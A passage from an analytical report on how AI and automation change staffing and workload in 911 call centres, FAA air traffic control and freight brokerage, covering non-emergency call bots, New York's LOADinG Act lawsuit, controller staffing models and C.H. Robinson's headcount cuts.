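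If all 285 calls were resolved and each would have taken a call-taker two minutes, the software would save nine and a half staff hours a day, or about two employees' work. If half of the callers ended up talking to a person anyway, it would save about one employee's work. That would be useful to a centre of 53 people, but too small to show up as layoffs. It might instead reduce overtime, vacancies or resignations, but Kane doesn't report any of these changes. Kane does write that staff can now concentrate on emergencies, which is plausible, but nobody seems to have timed their work to check.

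### Bigger percentages, fewer details

Other centres report larger reductions. *AI-Driven Transformation in 9-1-1 Operations* (2025), from the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, says AI cut non-emergency calls by up to 40% at Jeffcom 911 in Colorado. In Monterey County, California, the average reduction was 36%, with a peak near 39% in 2024.

Monterey's average is more useful than Jeffcom's "up to 40%", which may describe Jeffcom's best month. Both percentages apply only to non-emergency calls. If these make up 77% of all calls, as in Arlington, cutting them by 36% removes 28% of the centre's calls. The number of staff needed would probably fall by even less. In the hypothetical centre used for the staffing calculations, diverting 40% of all calls freed only one post in nine.

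NTIA drew on a symposium, four site visits and 14 interviews with leaders of emergency centres. It calls AI "a present-day necessity" and wants centres to adopt it faster. The percentages are probably about right as counts, because the leaders it interviewed can read a call count off a screen. Leaders, particularly those who chose the software, are less well placed to judge NTIA's other claim, that AI reduces burnout among call-takers.

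Some centres turn to AI because they can't fill their posts. Lake County, Indiana, was critically short of staff when it brought in an AI call-taker it named AVA. AVA handled more than 35,000 calls within months, according to CBS News' *Indiana 911 call center turns to AI to take non-emergency calls* (2026). That number doesn't show whether the county kept recruiting for its empty posts.

### New Orleans: only when nobody is free

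New Orleans uses AI on the 911 line itself, but under much narrower conditions. According to TechSpot's *A misleading headline made people think AI was replacing 911 dispatchers* (2026), the software can take a call only when every call-taker is busy and the caller is within about 200 metres of a crash that has already been reported. If the caller is reporting the same crash, the software can give them an update; otherwise, it transfers them to a person. The agency that runs the centre had been doing this for about two years when a Louisiana newspaper reported in a headline that AI would answer the city's 911 calls "instead of a human". The agency issued a correction.

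Calls about a crash are one of the clearest cases of call diversion adding capacity. Most of these callers tell the dispatcher nothing new, and without the software they would wait in the queue, along with anyone behind them who was having a heart attack. Software can talk to fifty people at once, so a sudden surge of calls causes much less delay. Arlington's storm workflow helped in the same way.

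The safeguard depends on how many people the centre employs. In the invented centre, without any diversion, about a fifth of callers find everyone busy when nine people are on duty, and about three fifths do when seven are. If a city let its staff shrink, a rule meant for occasional peaks would apply during much of an ordinary day without anyone changing it. In New Orleans, the 200-metre limit would still confine the software to calls near known crashes, but a centre that diverted every type of routine call whenever its staff were busy would have no such limit.

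### Emergencies on the non-emergency line

One reader of the New Orleans story asked about callers who pretend to order a pizza because they can't speak freely. Such callers are unlikely to reach the AI there. The danger is greater where AI answers the whole non-emergency line, because some people ring that line about real emergencies, either to avoid making a fuss or because they don't realise how serious the problem is.

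Some systems listen for words that suggest danger. Officials in Oneida County, New York, tested theirs with "fire" and "gun". The county's Anthony Picente told WRVO (2026) that when a caller says such a word, the conversation stops and the caller is transferred to a 911 dispatcher. A word list may send someone with a question about a fire permit to a dispatcher unnecessarily, which wastes a minute. It may also miss a possible stroke if the caller says only that their father has been "a bit muddled since lunch".

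In neighbouring Onondaga County, the software is supposed to recognise emergency "scenarios" as well as words, according to Central Current's *Onondaga County begins using AI to translate, transcribe and summarize 911 calls*. A language model may well do this better than a word list. Ben Winters of the Consumer Federation of America told Central Current that he would be "very worried" about missed emergencies if a bot sorted emergency calls. He said callers may not be comfortable explaining what is happening, and that call-takers train to draw the information out of them.

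Even a low error rate matters when there are so many calls. Onondaga takes almost 200,000 non-emergency calls a year. If, hypothetically, one in 500 were really urgent and the bot failed to recognise one in twenty of those, it would miss about 20 emergencies a year. People miss emergencies too, as the dispatchers in the Copenhagen trial did, so a fair test would compare the bot's misses with those of call-takers on similar calls.

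Kane gives no count of misrouted calls in Arlington. Onondaga's spokesman, Justin Sayles, said that other counties using the same product had raised no concerns. That is weak evidence, because a caller whom the bot misunderstands may hang up and dial 911 later, and the centre would have to link the two calls to discover the mistake.

Arlington's confirmation step prevents some errors because callers must agree that a link fits their problem before the software can send it. It doesn't help when callers are mistaken about the problem. A driver who assumes that their car was towed may search the linked web page for some time before concluding that it was stolen. A call-taker could have checked the tow records and started a theft report in the same conversation.

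### Seventeen people short in Onondaga

Onondaga County, which includes Syracuse, is an especially useful case because its officials discussed staffing in public before the bot went live. The centre was not failing, as staff answered 91% of emergency calls within ten seconds, according to the Onondaga County Department of Emergency Communications' *2024 Annual Report*. In June 2025, officials expected a class of eight recruits that autumn to fill the last of the centre's funded posts, according to the Onondaga County Legislature's *Public Safety Committee Minutes* (2025).

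By October they had finished a staffing analysis. Using a national standard that takes account of population and call volume, they concluded that the centre needed 17 more people. The centre had already filled almost all its funded posts and the county had no more to offer, so it remained far short of its own staffing target. This probably explains why a spokesman told Central Current a few months later that the centre had a significant staffing shortage.

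The Onondaga County Legislature's minutes record that officials at the same October meeting described the bot as the place "where a body is saved" and also said that the AI tools were "not replacing human beings". Both statements can be true if the bot saves the county from having to hire someone, though that would still be substitution. If the county would never have paid for those 17 people, the bot gives existing staff some relief they would not otherwise have got.

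The amount of relief depends on how long the diverted calls take. If each takes three minutes, 200,000 calls a year add up to 10,000 hours of work, or about six employees' time. To do the work of the 17 missing employees, the bot would have to save eight and a half minutes of staff time on each of the 200,000 calls, including any it hands back, which it almost certainly can't do. But the county expected to spend only $350,000 in 2026 on the whole package of AI tools, or about $20,600 for each missing employee, well below a year's pay for a full-time job.

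The officials also told legislators that people who spend 85% or more of their time on calls eventually burn out. Operators in the drone studies did worse when they were busy more than 70% of the time. To get from 85% to 70%, a centre would have to cut its work by about 18% while keeping all its staff. Diverting calls on the scale Monterey reports might be just enough to do that.

One legislator asked whether advertising the bot would encourage more people to call, and was told it would not. However, quicker answers may well bring in some extra calls. These would add little work unless the bot transferred many of them to staff.

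Each new recruit in Onondaga trains alongside an experienced colleague, so two people do one person's work. Officials said this was part of the reason overtime looked high, and they expected this to continue for at least another year. Overtime should therefore fall when the training ends, whether or not the bot works, so comparing overtime before and after the bot's introduction could easily overstate the bot's effect.

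### Can a county give its employees' work to software?

In October 2026 the Civil Service Employees Association (CSEA), the union representing Onondaga County's dispatchers, sued to stop the county from using AI to answer certain non-emergency calls (Moss, *Dispatchers Union Sues Over AI Handling Some Calls*, 2026). The union argues that state law prohibits transferring government employees' work to AI software (Police1, *N.Y. dispatcher union sues, alleging AI tool that answers some non-emergency calls*, 2026).

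Section 80(10) of New York's Civil Service Law, part of a package known as the LOADinG Act, fits this description. New York State Legislature's *A. 9487*, which extends the section to counties, contains two prohibitions. The use of AI may not result in the "discharge, displacement or loss of position" of employees, which includes cutting their wages or non-overtime hours. It also may not result in the "transfer of existing duties and functions currently performed by employees" to an AI system. The section expires on July 1, 2028.

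These protections originally applied only to state agencies. The Manhattan Institute's *New York's LOADinG Act*, a critical history from a free-market think tank, says that an amendment the governor signed in February 2026 extended them to county employees. CSEA's *Protecting Local Government Employees from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a leaflet for members, gives the starting date as December 19, 2025. The dates may differ because the amendment ties its start date to that of an earlier act from December.

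The union has a strong argument on the second prohibition, because employees were answering calls about barking dogs and software now answers them, or soon will. It doesn't matter under that clause whether anyone loses pay. The county's explanation to legislators in June 2025 doesn't help its case. Officials said that staff were passing non-emergency calls to another person on an information line, and that each call "would be transferred to this computer service" instead.

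Before the union sued, the county said publicly that the tools would relieve overworked staff, limit burnout and free call-takers for emergencies, without replacing anyone. This is a good answer to the first prohibition, on lost jobs, but it doesn't really address the second. As of mid-October the case was newly filed, and the Manhattan Institute, writing before the suit, had found no court or agency decision that interpreted the law's main terms.

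A county in this position could also argue that its software is not an "artificial intelligence system" under the law. According to the Manhattan Institute, the definition covers systems whose predictions, recommendations or decisions directly affect the public, and excludes basic automation and pre-recorded, rule-based systems. Something like Arlington's first version, which sends out a few fixed links, might be excluded. A bot that holds a conversation and decides whether the caller needs a dispatcher probably would not be, especially as Byte Back's *New York LOADinG Act Amended* mentions the functioning of emergency services when it describes what the law covers. If judges drew the line there, the law would push centres towards simpler software, which may be worse at detecting emergencies.

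The Manhattan Institute argues that the law blocks almost any productivity improvement from AI in government, because the gains come from moving tasks from people to software. This is right about bots that answer calls but too sweeping as a general claim. Onondaga bought several tools from the same company, and the law affects them differently:

- Live transcription gives call-takers a text to check while they go on taking their own notes, so it transfers little or nothing.
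- Automatic translation would take work from an outside interpreting company, whose interpreters are not county employees.
- Automatic quality checks might be a transfer, since a member of staff has been reviewing calls by hand. That person can review only a small share of them, however, and often weeks late.
- The non-emergency bot takes over whole calls, which is the clearest transfer of the four.

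So the law allows tools that help a person handle a call, but it rules out removing a task, even where that would reduce the workload of people who are close to burning out.

One likely reason the call-takers' union opposes that relief is that management decides how to use the freed time. A legal right to block the software would give the union a say in that decision. Pay is probably another reason. In 2025 the same union filed a charge against the prosecutor's office in Nassau County over an automated system that took over routine data entry. Staff had usually done this work at night, and it had been a source of overtime pay, Newsday reported. Less overtime lightens each worker's load but also reduces their pay, and some workers would rather have the money.

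Unions elsewhere can use their contracts instead. In Hamilton County, Ohio, communications officers sent the county a cease-and-desist letter over its plan to let AI answer non-emergency calls. They objected to its "unilateral implementation" and demanded that the county bargain first, and the county put the plan on hold, according to WCPO's *Hamilton County Emergency Communications Center's proposed AI system on hold*. Max Keenan, chief executive of the company that makes the software, told WCPO that more than 50 agencies use it and that it had "not taken a single job in the US". He may be right about dismissals, but a vendor can't easily know how many posts its customers would have created or filled without the product. Keenan also compared giving routine calls to 911 operators to training Navy SEALs and then using them as mall cops. The comparison overlooks how exhausting a shift of only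 emergency calls would be.

Even if the union in New York won completely, the law would protect only work that employees already do. The original 2024 act also barred agencies from giving AI "future duties" that employees would ordinarily perform, but legislators repealed that clause before it took effect. The law therefore doesn't cover the 17 positions that were needed according to Onondaga's analysis but that the county never funded. Call volume is one of the inputs to that analysis. If the county repeats it after a bot has taken over most non-emergency calls, and counts only the calls that reach staff, the staffing target will fall and the shortage will shrink even if the county hires no one.

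## Air traffic control: a lower staffing target justified by efficiency

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which employs air traffic controllers at more than 300 US facilities, reduced its controller shortage in May 2026 by lowering its staffing target. *The Air Traffic Controller Workforce Plan 2026* puts the number of certified controllers the agency needs at 12,563, down from 14,633. The FAA had about 11,000 at the time, so the shortage fell from about 3,600 to 1,600.

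The FAA also calculates that existing controllers could make up the rest. Their "time on position", when they are controlling traffic, averages about four hours of an eight-hour shift. The FAA thinks scheduling software could raise this to more than five hours. The agency was not using such software when it published the plan, so this gain is a forecast.

### One multiplier explains most of the cut

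The target starts from the number of controllers needed on a busy day, one with more traffic than nine days in ten. The FAA multiplies that number by an availability factor to allow for days off, leave, training and other duties:

Availability factor = (full-time hours ÷ hours available) × 7/5

A full-time year is 2,087 hours. The 7/5 ratio reflects that facilities need cover seven days a week and controllers work five. The plan lowers the factor from 2.14 to 1.87. Applying the new factor to the old target gives 14,633 × 1.87 ÷ 2.14 = 12,787, so this change accounts for about 1,850 of the 2,070 posts cut from the target.

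The two targets also seem to come from different models. FAA operations staff and the National Air Traffic Controllers Association (NATCA), the controllers' union, jointly developed the model behind the 14,633 target. The FAA's finance office has its own, older model. Congress asked for an independent comparison, which the National Academies published as *The Air Traffic Controller Workforce Imperative* (2025).

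| Model | Hours a year for leave and other duties | Availability factor | Target | Controllers needed on a busy day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint FAA-union model, 2024 | 720 | 2.14 | 14,633 | 6,838 |
| Finance office model, 2024 | 485 | 1.82 | 12,242 | 6,727 |
| May 2026 plan | about 525 | 1.87 | 12,563 | 6,718 |

(The last column is the target divided by the factor. It is approximate, because the finance office sets some facilities' targets by another method.)

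The model the FAA calls new looks very much like the old one with a slightly higher factor. Scaling the finance office's 2024 target up to the new factor gives 12,578, within 15 of the new target. The new target is 321 higher than the finance office's earlier figure.

The number of controllers needed at work on a busy day differs by no more than 2% across the three rows. The rows also differ in how much of the year each controller spends on other things, mainly "other duties" such as training, team meetings and safety groups. The joint model includes 336 hours a year for these. The finance office starts from the 200 hours in its time records and assumes that controllers can fit 72 of them into quiet periods, which leaves 128.

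The National Academies concluded that nobody knows the right number of hours, but thought 336 was probably too high and 200 too low, partly because the time records are incomplete and controllers at some facilities had skipped or rushed their training. The new factor allows about 40 hours a year more than the finance office's old one, which is roughly a sixth of the difference between the old factor and the joint model.

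This part of the cut doesn't depend on any software. If the allowance is too small, controllers will have to do the extra training on overtime or go without it.

### What happened to time on position

The FAA's plan gives average hours per eight-hour shift for every fiscal year since 2008, along with overtime. Four of those years show the pattern:

| Fiscal year | On position | Other duties | "Available" | Overtime rate | Overtime cost |
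|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 4.68 | 0.91 | 1.91 | 2.4% | $64 million |
| 2012 | 4.12 | 1.11 | 2.27 | 2.1% | $66 million |
| 2019 | 4.12 | 1.10 | 2.27 | 4.5% | $140 million |
| 2025 | 4.01 | 1.20 | 2.30 | 7.3% | $259 million |

(The three kinds of hours add up to 7.5, and the FAA notes that they leave out an hour of breaks. That makes an eight-hour shift eight and a half hours long, which doesn't inspire confidence in the timekeeping.)

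The FAA blames the overtime on staff shortages and argues that better use of each shift would reduce it. But most of the fall in time on position happened by 2012, while overtime was also falling slightly. Since then, time on position has barely changed and the overtime rate has more than tripled. Poor scheduling may still waste shifts, but a drop in time on position can't explain most of the rise in overtime.

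According to the National Academies, traffic rose 4% between 2010 and 2024 while the number of controllers and trainees fell 13%. Each person therefore handled about 20% more traffic, which casts doubt on the FAA's reference to "decreasing productivity trends".

Each hour on position also covered roughly a quarter more traffic in 2024 than in 2010. Yearly time on position per person fell by about 5%, including overtime and assuming that overtime shifts contain the usual share of traffic work. There were 13% fewer people, so total hours on position fell by about 18%. FAA officials suggested that smoother traffic flows had made controllers more productive, but the National Academies couldn't test this. Supervisors may also have combined positions, giving one controller the traffic of two.

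### What a fifth hour would mean

The total hours a facility's controllers must spend on position depend on its traffic and how many positions it opens. If neither changes, average time on position can rise only if controllers work fewer shifts in total. Ending all overtime would raise the average from 4.0 hours to about 4.3, if the plan's 7.3% overtime figure is a share of all hours worked. In principle, then, the FAA could cover today's traffic without overtime by adding about 20 minutes on position to each shift.

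An average of five hours would free another 40 minutes per shift. The FAA could use that time to open more positions with fewer aircraft each, release people for training, or handle more flights. It could also employ fewer controllers than it otherwise would.

If the FAA instead employed the 12,563 certified controllers in its target and used no overtime, time on position at today's traffic would fall to about 3.8 hours per shift. The FAA treats this as equivalent to having controllers spend five hours per shift on position, which it states "would meet current staffing targets". But at five hours, each controller would spend about a third more time working traffic.

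Controllers on six-day weeks could still gain from the change. They would go from six shifts with four hours on position to five shifts with five hours, so they would spend about as long controlling traffic each week (25 hours instead of 24) and have an extra day off. Most controllers work less overtime than that. The average controller spends about 21.6 hours a week on position, which would rise by 16%.

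The joint model, which the union prefers, implies that a controller can spend about 6.2 hours on position during a busy day, so five hours is feasible. A yearly average is harder to raise because it includes quiet days. In 2024 the facility averages ranged from 2.98 to 5.08 hours, according to the National Academies, so a national average above five would require almost every facility to match or beat that year's highest. The FAA's goal would also exceed the ceiling in the finance office's model, which adds staff where needed to keep the yearly average at or below five. That ceiling applies to setting staffing targets, not to running shifts.

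It is also unclear how much of the 2.3 "available" hours is free. The National Academies explain that this category includes recovery time after a stint on position and is the timekeeping system's default, so some training and meetings are probably recorded in it by mistake.

### Scheduling software

The best evidence for the FAA's view comes from the control tower in Columbus, Ohio. Between 2019 and 2024, traffic there fell 8% and certified staff grew 3%, yet overtime rose 23%. Local managers were scheduling 187 shifts a week, while the FAA's software calculated that 139 were enough. According to an FAA case study that the National Academies quote, employees complained of mandatory six-day weeks with "nothing to do" on their overtime days.

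The only benefit of a compulsory sixth day with nothing to do is the overtime pay. But cutting shifts would make the remaining ones much fuller. If staff had worked all 187 shifts and the tower had cut them to 139, average time on position would have risen from 4 hours 20 minutes to about 5 hours 50 minutes. The real increase would be smaller because some people on a schedule are on leave or in training.

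Columbus is not an isolated case. The National Academies found 71 facilities, 23% of the total, where traffic fell and staffing improved but overtime per person rose, by 82% on average. At another 82 facilities, where traffic rose and staffing got worse, overtime rose by 138%. Scheduling software could help the first group a lot. The second group may have few wasted shifts to remove, and a controller who transfers there from an overstaffed facility typically needs a year and a half to recertify.

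In the plan, the FAA calls it "difficult to understand" why the agency has no automated scheduling tools, though the National Academies had described the reason a year earlier. The FAA acquired a scheduling package in 2010, tried it at radar centres, and made many changes in response to 264 requests from users and a joint working group. The union reported that the package was full of bugs, conflicted with the 2016 labour contract and took managers two weeks to learn. The FAA gave up on a national rollout in 2017.

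Better software could also protect controllers from exhausting schedules. Since January 2025, FAA rules have required 10 hours off between shifts and 12 hours off before and after a midnight shift. The FAA also planned to end the "rattler" in 2026. The rattler is a popular schedule that packs two afternoon shifts, two morning shifts and a midnight shift into less than five days, followed by at least 80 hours off. It used to leave as little as eight hours off before the midnight shift, and some controllers reported sleeping for three of those hours.

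The FAA found more than 4,000 violations of fatigue rules in the schedules that facilities published for 2024. The scheduling system most facilities use does almost nothing to prevent them. Software that blocked the publication of schedules that violate these rules would be a clear improvement, regardless of its effect on time on position.

Longer rest periods make it harder to fill every shift efficiently. Neither the joint model nor the finance office's model accounts for rest between shifts, so both may understate the number of controllers needed under the new rules. A manager who sets the software to minimise the number of shifts will tend to get rosters at the legal limits, with little slack for a storm or a sick colleague.

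### Data link and electronic flight strips

The plan also covers tools that controllers use while directing traffic. Data link lets them send pilots instructions as text instead of speaking over the radio. Electronic flight strips replace the paper slips that hold each flight's details. The FAA expects both to reduce workload. This is plausible, since retired controllers in NASA's simulations seemed to cope better with heavy traffic when software handled routine exchanges. However, the plan gives no measured effect for either tool.

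These tools are meant to reduce the work per flight, while scheduling software increases the number of flights each controller handles in a shift. In an invented example, a controller handles 30 aircraft an hour, each aircraft takes 1.2 minutes of work, and the new tools cut that time by 10%.

| What changes | Hours on position | Aircraft per hour | Minutes of work per aircraft | Minutes of work per shift |
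|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 30 | 1.2 | 144 |
| Control tools only | 4 | 30 | 1.08 | 130 |
| Scheduling software only | 5 | 30 | 1.2 | 180 |
| Both | 5 | 30 | 1.08 | 162 |
| Both, with more aircraft per controller | 5 | 33.3 | 1.08 | 180 |

With both the tools and the fifth hour, each flight takes less work, but the shift contains 12.5% more work than before. The tools would have to save 20% of the work per flight to offset the fifth hour. In the last row, supervisors respond to the saving by giving each controller more aircraft, so the tools no longer lighten the shift.

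A lighter load per flight could also lead to a lower staffing target. The finance office's model uses estimates of how long each task takes, dating from 2008 for towers, 2009 for approach control and 2015 for the centres that handle aircraft between airports. The National Academies want the FAA to update them, which is sensible because the oldest are 18 years old. But if the tools save time, an update will reduce the number of controllers the model requires. The FAA would then be using the time saved to justify employing fewer people, and controllers would get less relief from their workload.

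### The union's objections and the FAA's case

The union's main complaint is that the FAA returned to a finance office model that was already wrong. NATCA (2024) wanted the FAA to replace its "Finance-driven" plan with the joint model's targets, which the research organisation MITRE had validated. The union later argued that the finance office relies on flawed time records and ignores work that FAA orders and the labour contract require (NATCA). When the National Academies preferred the finance office's model, the union responded in *National Academies of Sciences Report Doubles Down on Failed Controller Staffing Model* (2025) that this model was the root cause of the staffing crisis.

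The National Academies have a good answer to the charge about the crisis. Between 2013 and 2023, the FAA hired only about two thirds of the controllers required under the model, largely because of government shutdowns, budget cuts and the pandemic. About 30% of facilities were more than 10% below their staffing targets and another 30% were more than 10% above, so the FAA never really followed the model. The union's point about time records is stronger, and the National Academies largely accept it.

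The FAA (2026) said when it announced the plan that it had based the target on the National Academies' findings. That is accurate for the choice of model. The National Academies also supported better scheduling tools and incentives for controllers to move to understaffed facilities, but they didn't recommend a factor of 1.87 or an average of more than five hours on position. They could not validate either model, and they asked the FAA to check its confidential safety data for whether facilities that meet their targets have fewer close calls, and to re-examine whether controllers have enough time for other duties. The union told reporters that it had no part in developing the new plan and was reviewing it, according to AVweb's *FAA Lowers Controller Staffing Target*.

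The FAA argues that chronic overtime causes fatigue, burnout and resignations, and that hiring alone won't end the overtime soon enough. It hasn't used the lower target to reduce hiring. Its goals of 2,200, 2,300 and 2,400 recruits for 2026 to 2028 are the same as in *The Air Traffic Controller Workforce Plan 2025*. *FAA Reports Record Controller Trainee Hiring* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the agency took on a record 2,235 trainees in fiscal 2026. Training capacity is the main limit on growth, so a higher target would not have produced many more controllers by now. The FAA expects to have 11,312 certified controllers in late 2028, about 1,250 below the lower target.

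The effect on jobs would come later. The National Academies estimated that the FAA would not reach the joint model's target until after 2032. If the lower target stands, the FAA can stop expanding its workforce at about 2,000 fewer controllers than that target, and it will never advertise those jobs.

The FAA may report reaching the target earlier than that, because it is adopting a measure that gives partial credit for trainees. The National Academies recommended this measure, and it is reasonable because many trainees already work some positions alone. For illustration, if each trainee counted as half a controller, the September 2025 workforce would have been about 100 short of 12,563.

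### A pay rise in exchange for efficiency

In April 2026 Congress set aside $140 million for a 3.8% raise for controllers. They received 1%, and the law made the other 2.8% conditional on FAA administrator Bryan Bedford finding improvements in scheduling, the use of staff or other efficiencies. Two senators objected to "squeezing more 'utilization'" out of overworked people (Ryan, *Senators Press FAA Over Controller Pay Raise*, 2026). The same day, the Washington Examiner published warnings from more than 400 self-identified controllers that the system was at breaking point (Giaritelli, *Hundreds of air traffic controllers come out against FAA and NATCA*, 2026). They chose to come forward, so they may not be typical, but the headline suggests that the union doesn't speak for all its members.

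In October, the FAA and the union agreed on a 2.8% pay increase for controllers, backdated to the start of the year. In return, according to Ryan (2026), in *FAA, NATCA Agree To 2.8% Controller Pay Increase*, facilities will track employees' time, and local managers and union representatives will write scheduling guidelines based on expected traffic. Transfers will favour the facilities with the worst staffing shortages.

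The guidelines may not change much, because the labour contract already required local managers and union officials to negotiate the number of people on each shift based on the forecast workload. The raise is also modest. If the $140 million covers a full year of the 3.8% raise, the 2.8% is worth about $103 million. Controllers earned $259 million in overtime in 2025, so if better scheduling cut overtime by 40%, the lost pay would cancel out that gain.

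## Company records: freight brokers, customer support and driverless cars

The FAA's fifth hour on position is a forecast, but several private companies have already automated routine work and given figures on the staff involved. These companies usually have an interest in how the figures look. C.H. Robinson, a freight broker whose AI answers emailed requests for quotes, has repeatedly told investors since 2023 that it can grow without hiring, which investors like to hear.

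### What C.H. Robinson's software took over

By March 2026 the company had hundreds of AI agents, programs that each carry out a step in moving a load. According to C.H. Robinson (2026), they produce a price quote in 32 seconds, down from just over two minutes in an earlier version. They process an order in 90 seconds and book pickup and delivery appointments across 42,000 locations. Other agents track freight, match loads to trucks and handle invoices.

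One of the newer uses is handling missed pickups of small shipments, which share a truck with other customers' freight. When a trucking company fails to collect one, somebody has to find out why and decide whether to send a truck back. In January, C.H. Robinson (2026) reported that AI agents had automated 95% of these checks and that return trips had fallen by 42%. If so, the software saves fuel and drivers' time as well as office work.

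The company also analysed truckload shipments between January 2024 and January 2026. When AI handled the orders and appointments, shipments got moving 11% faster on average and had 7% better on-time pickup. These are correlations, and the AI may well have handled the easier shipments, such as those from customers who write clear orders.

### A quarter fewer employees

C.H. Robinson had 15,577 employees in the third quarter of 2023, Dave Bozeman's first full quarter as chief executive, according to FreightWaves' *At C.H. Robinson, improved profitability, productivity and a lot fewer workers*. By the end of 2025 it had about 12,085, according to FreightWaves' *Headcount falls at C.H. Robinson as automation, AI reshape brokerage*. The Loadstar's *CH Robinson snaps up DeSpir Logistics in $75m cash deal* (2026) gives the headcount for early 2026.

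| Quarter | Whole company | North American trucking division |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2023 | 15,577 | 6,278 |
| First quarter of 2024 | 14,990 | 6,004 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 12,858 | 5,283 |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 12,085 | 4,970 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 11,705 | |

The total fell by 25% in two and a half years. (A caption in the second FreightWaves article says the company cut its workforce by 29% in a year, but the article's own figures show a fall of 19% over seven quarters.)

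Some of those people left because C.H. Robinson sold its European trucking operations to sennder, a Berlin logistics company, in a deal completed in February 2025. sennder expected the combined business to have 1,700 employees, including its own, so fewer than 1,700 people can have moved with the sale. C.H. Robinson's headcount fell by about 3,500 between the third quarter of 2023 and the end of 2025, so the sale explains less than half of that fall, and none of the 21% fall in the North American trucking division.

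Weak demand for freight doesn't directly explain that division's cuts either. C.H. Robinson (2025) reported that the division's volume in the third quarter of 2025 was 3.0% higher than a year earlier, while the Cass Freight Shipment Index, a common measure of the North American market, was down 7.2%. The division had 7.3% fewer employees, so volume per employee rose by about 11%.

The company cut staff while winning business from other brokers. Enough new freight could in theory have kept all its dispatchers busy, but it gained far too little. If its competitors also lost work, the effect on jobs across the industry was larger than the company's own headcount shows.

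The slump probably helps explain why the cuts began. C.H. Robinson announced about 650 layoffs in November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT. C.H. Robinson's *Form 10-K* (2026) shows that truckload gross profit, roughly what is left after paying the trucking companies, fell by a third in 2023, from $1.56 billion to $1.04 billion, and was still only $1.05 billion in 2025. FreightWaves' *C.H. Robinson has weak quarter as expected, but productivity rises* describes a quarter in which revenue fell 27.8% and operating income fell 60.5%, and the company was already advertising its productivity gains. Managers under that much pressure would have looked for savings even without language models.

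A slump can also make productivity look better than it is, because brokers need fewer phone calls to find a truck when there are more trucks than loads. C.H. Robinson's executives are confident that the company can handle a recovery without adding many people, but trucks get harder to find in a recovery.

### How much of it was AI?

The company credits "Lean AI", its name for a combination of AI and lean management, a method of finding and removing wasted steps. A comparison of its two main divisions suggests that lean management contributed much of the improvement. In October 2025 Bozeman compared the AI programme's progress to a nine-inning baseball game, putting the trucking division in the third inning and the division that arranges ocean and air freight in the first. Yet the ocean and air division had raised its productivity by more than 55% since the end of 2022, and AI that had barely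 started can't account for most of that gain.

The recent gains in ocean freight are also weaker than the total. In the third quarter of 2025 the division had 6.7% fewer employees than a year earlier, but its work had shrunk at about the same rate, with 7.0% fewer ocean shipments and 10.0% less air tonnage. Customs transactions fell by only 1.5%, so output per person rose there if the customs staff shrank as fast as the rest of the division.

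C.H. Robinson also claims that shipments per person per day have risen by more than 40% since 2022. In the trucking division, a 21% cut in staff with no change in volume would give a rise of about 26%. The rest must come from growth in volume or from gains made before the third quarter of 2023, when the slump was the main pressure. The claim may be accurate, but it covers layoffs, reorganisation and several generations of software, and their effects cannot be separated.

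Executives have an interest in how that credit is shared. FreightWaves reports that finance chief Damon Lee is committed to "further decoupling of head count from volume" and sees no plateau in productivity. Michael Castagnetto, who runs the trucking division, said he didn't "buy the idea that there's a limit". The Loadstar reports that Arun Rajan, the strategy chief who presents many of the AI results, received a special equity award meant partly to reward financial overperformance. This is a reason to doubt the explanation given for the headcount figures, though it doesn't make the figures wrong.

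### The people who stayed

The company says its goal "is not to replace people", but it also lists growing volume without a matching growth in headcount as a benefit of its technology. These statements are compatible only if replacing people means dismissing them, because a broker that used to hire when freight grew, and no longer does, is using software instead of new employees.

C.H. Robinson may not have needed to dismiss many people. Lee put annual staff turnover at a low to mid-teens percentage and said the company could manage headcount mainly by not replacing people who left. At 12% a year, a company that hired nobody would lose a quarter of its staff in two and a quarter years, slightly more than C.H. Robinson lost. But C.H. Robinson kept hiring for roles that deal with customers and trucking companies, and it recorded charges for workforce reductions. In early 2026 it offered buyouts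 to a group of managers. FreightWaves' source said about 160 received the offer and 26 accepted.

Whether the remaining staff are busier depends on how much time the software saves them. If each person handles 40% more shipments in the same hours, the average shipment has to take 29% less staff time for the workload to stay the same. The 37 million shipments the company managed in 2025 come to about 12 per employee per working day, counting all staff, including engineers and accountants. In an eight-hour day, that is 40 minutes per shipment. If that is 29% less than before, each shipment used to take 56 minutes of staff time, and the software and the reorganisation together have to save 16 minutes per shipment to keep the workload the same.

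A saving of 16 minutes is plausible for some loads. A person took seven minutes on average to type in one emailed order, and the quote, the appointments and the tracking calls took additional time. But some customers' computers already sent their orders directly to C.H. Robinson's, so automating the typing saved no time on those. If the average saving is below 16 minutes, people are working harder or longer. Data on working hours or handling times would settle the question, but the company's quarterly figures include neither.

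Turnover in the low to mid-teens is only weak evidence that staff weren't overloaded. Overloaded people tend to quit, but less often when nobody else is hiring, and other brokers were in the same slump. Some of those who stayed earned more. The trucking division's operating expenses fell by only 0.2% in the third quarter of 2025 despite the 7.3% cut in staff, partly because of higher incentive pay. Its gross profit rose by about $23 million and its operating income by about $24 million, so the rest of the gain went to shareholders.

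C.H. Robinson's later headcounts will be harder to interpret because of a merger. In October 2026 the company agreed to buy RXO, a rival broker, for $5.8 billion, and it expects to save $300 million a year within two years, according to The STAT Trade Times' *C.H. Robinson to acquire RXO in $5.8bn deal* (2026). Headcount will jump when RXO's staff arrive and then probably fall as the company removes duplicate jobs. It will be easy to credit AI with savings that came from the merger, as it is when emergency centres merge and buy software in the same year.

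### An AI assistant for customer support agents

A cleaner test compares similar workers in one company, some with the software and some without. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond made this comparison in *Generative AI at Work* (2025), using data on 5,172 customer support agents at a large software company. The agents, most of them in the Philippines, used text chat to answer technical questions from small US businesses.

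Starting in late 2020, the company gave about 1,600 of its customer support agents an AI assistant, in stages. The assistant monitored each conversation and suggested replies or links to technical documents, which the agent could use, edit or ignore. It was trained on past chats, particularly those of the most successful agents. The staged rollout let the researchers compare changes in agents' results with changes among colleagues who didn't have the assistant yet. This helped separate the assistant's effect from that of events, such as a slump or a new chief executive, that would have affected both groups.

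Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more issues per hour. They finished chats faster, handled more of them at once and resolved a slightly larger share. The least experienced and least skilled agents gained the most, roughly 30%. Agents who had the assistant and two months of experience did as well as agents who had more than six months of experience but no assistant. The best agents became slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell a little.

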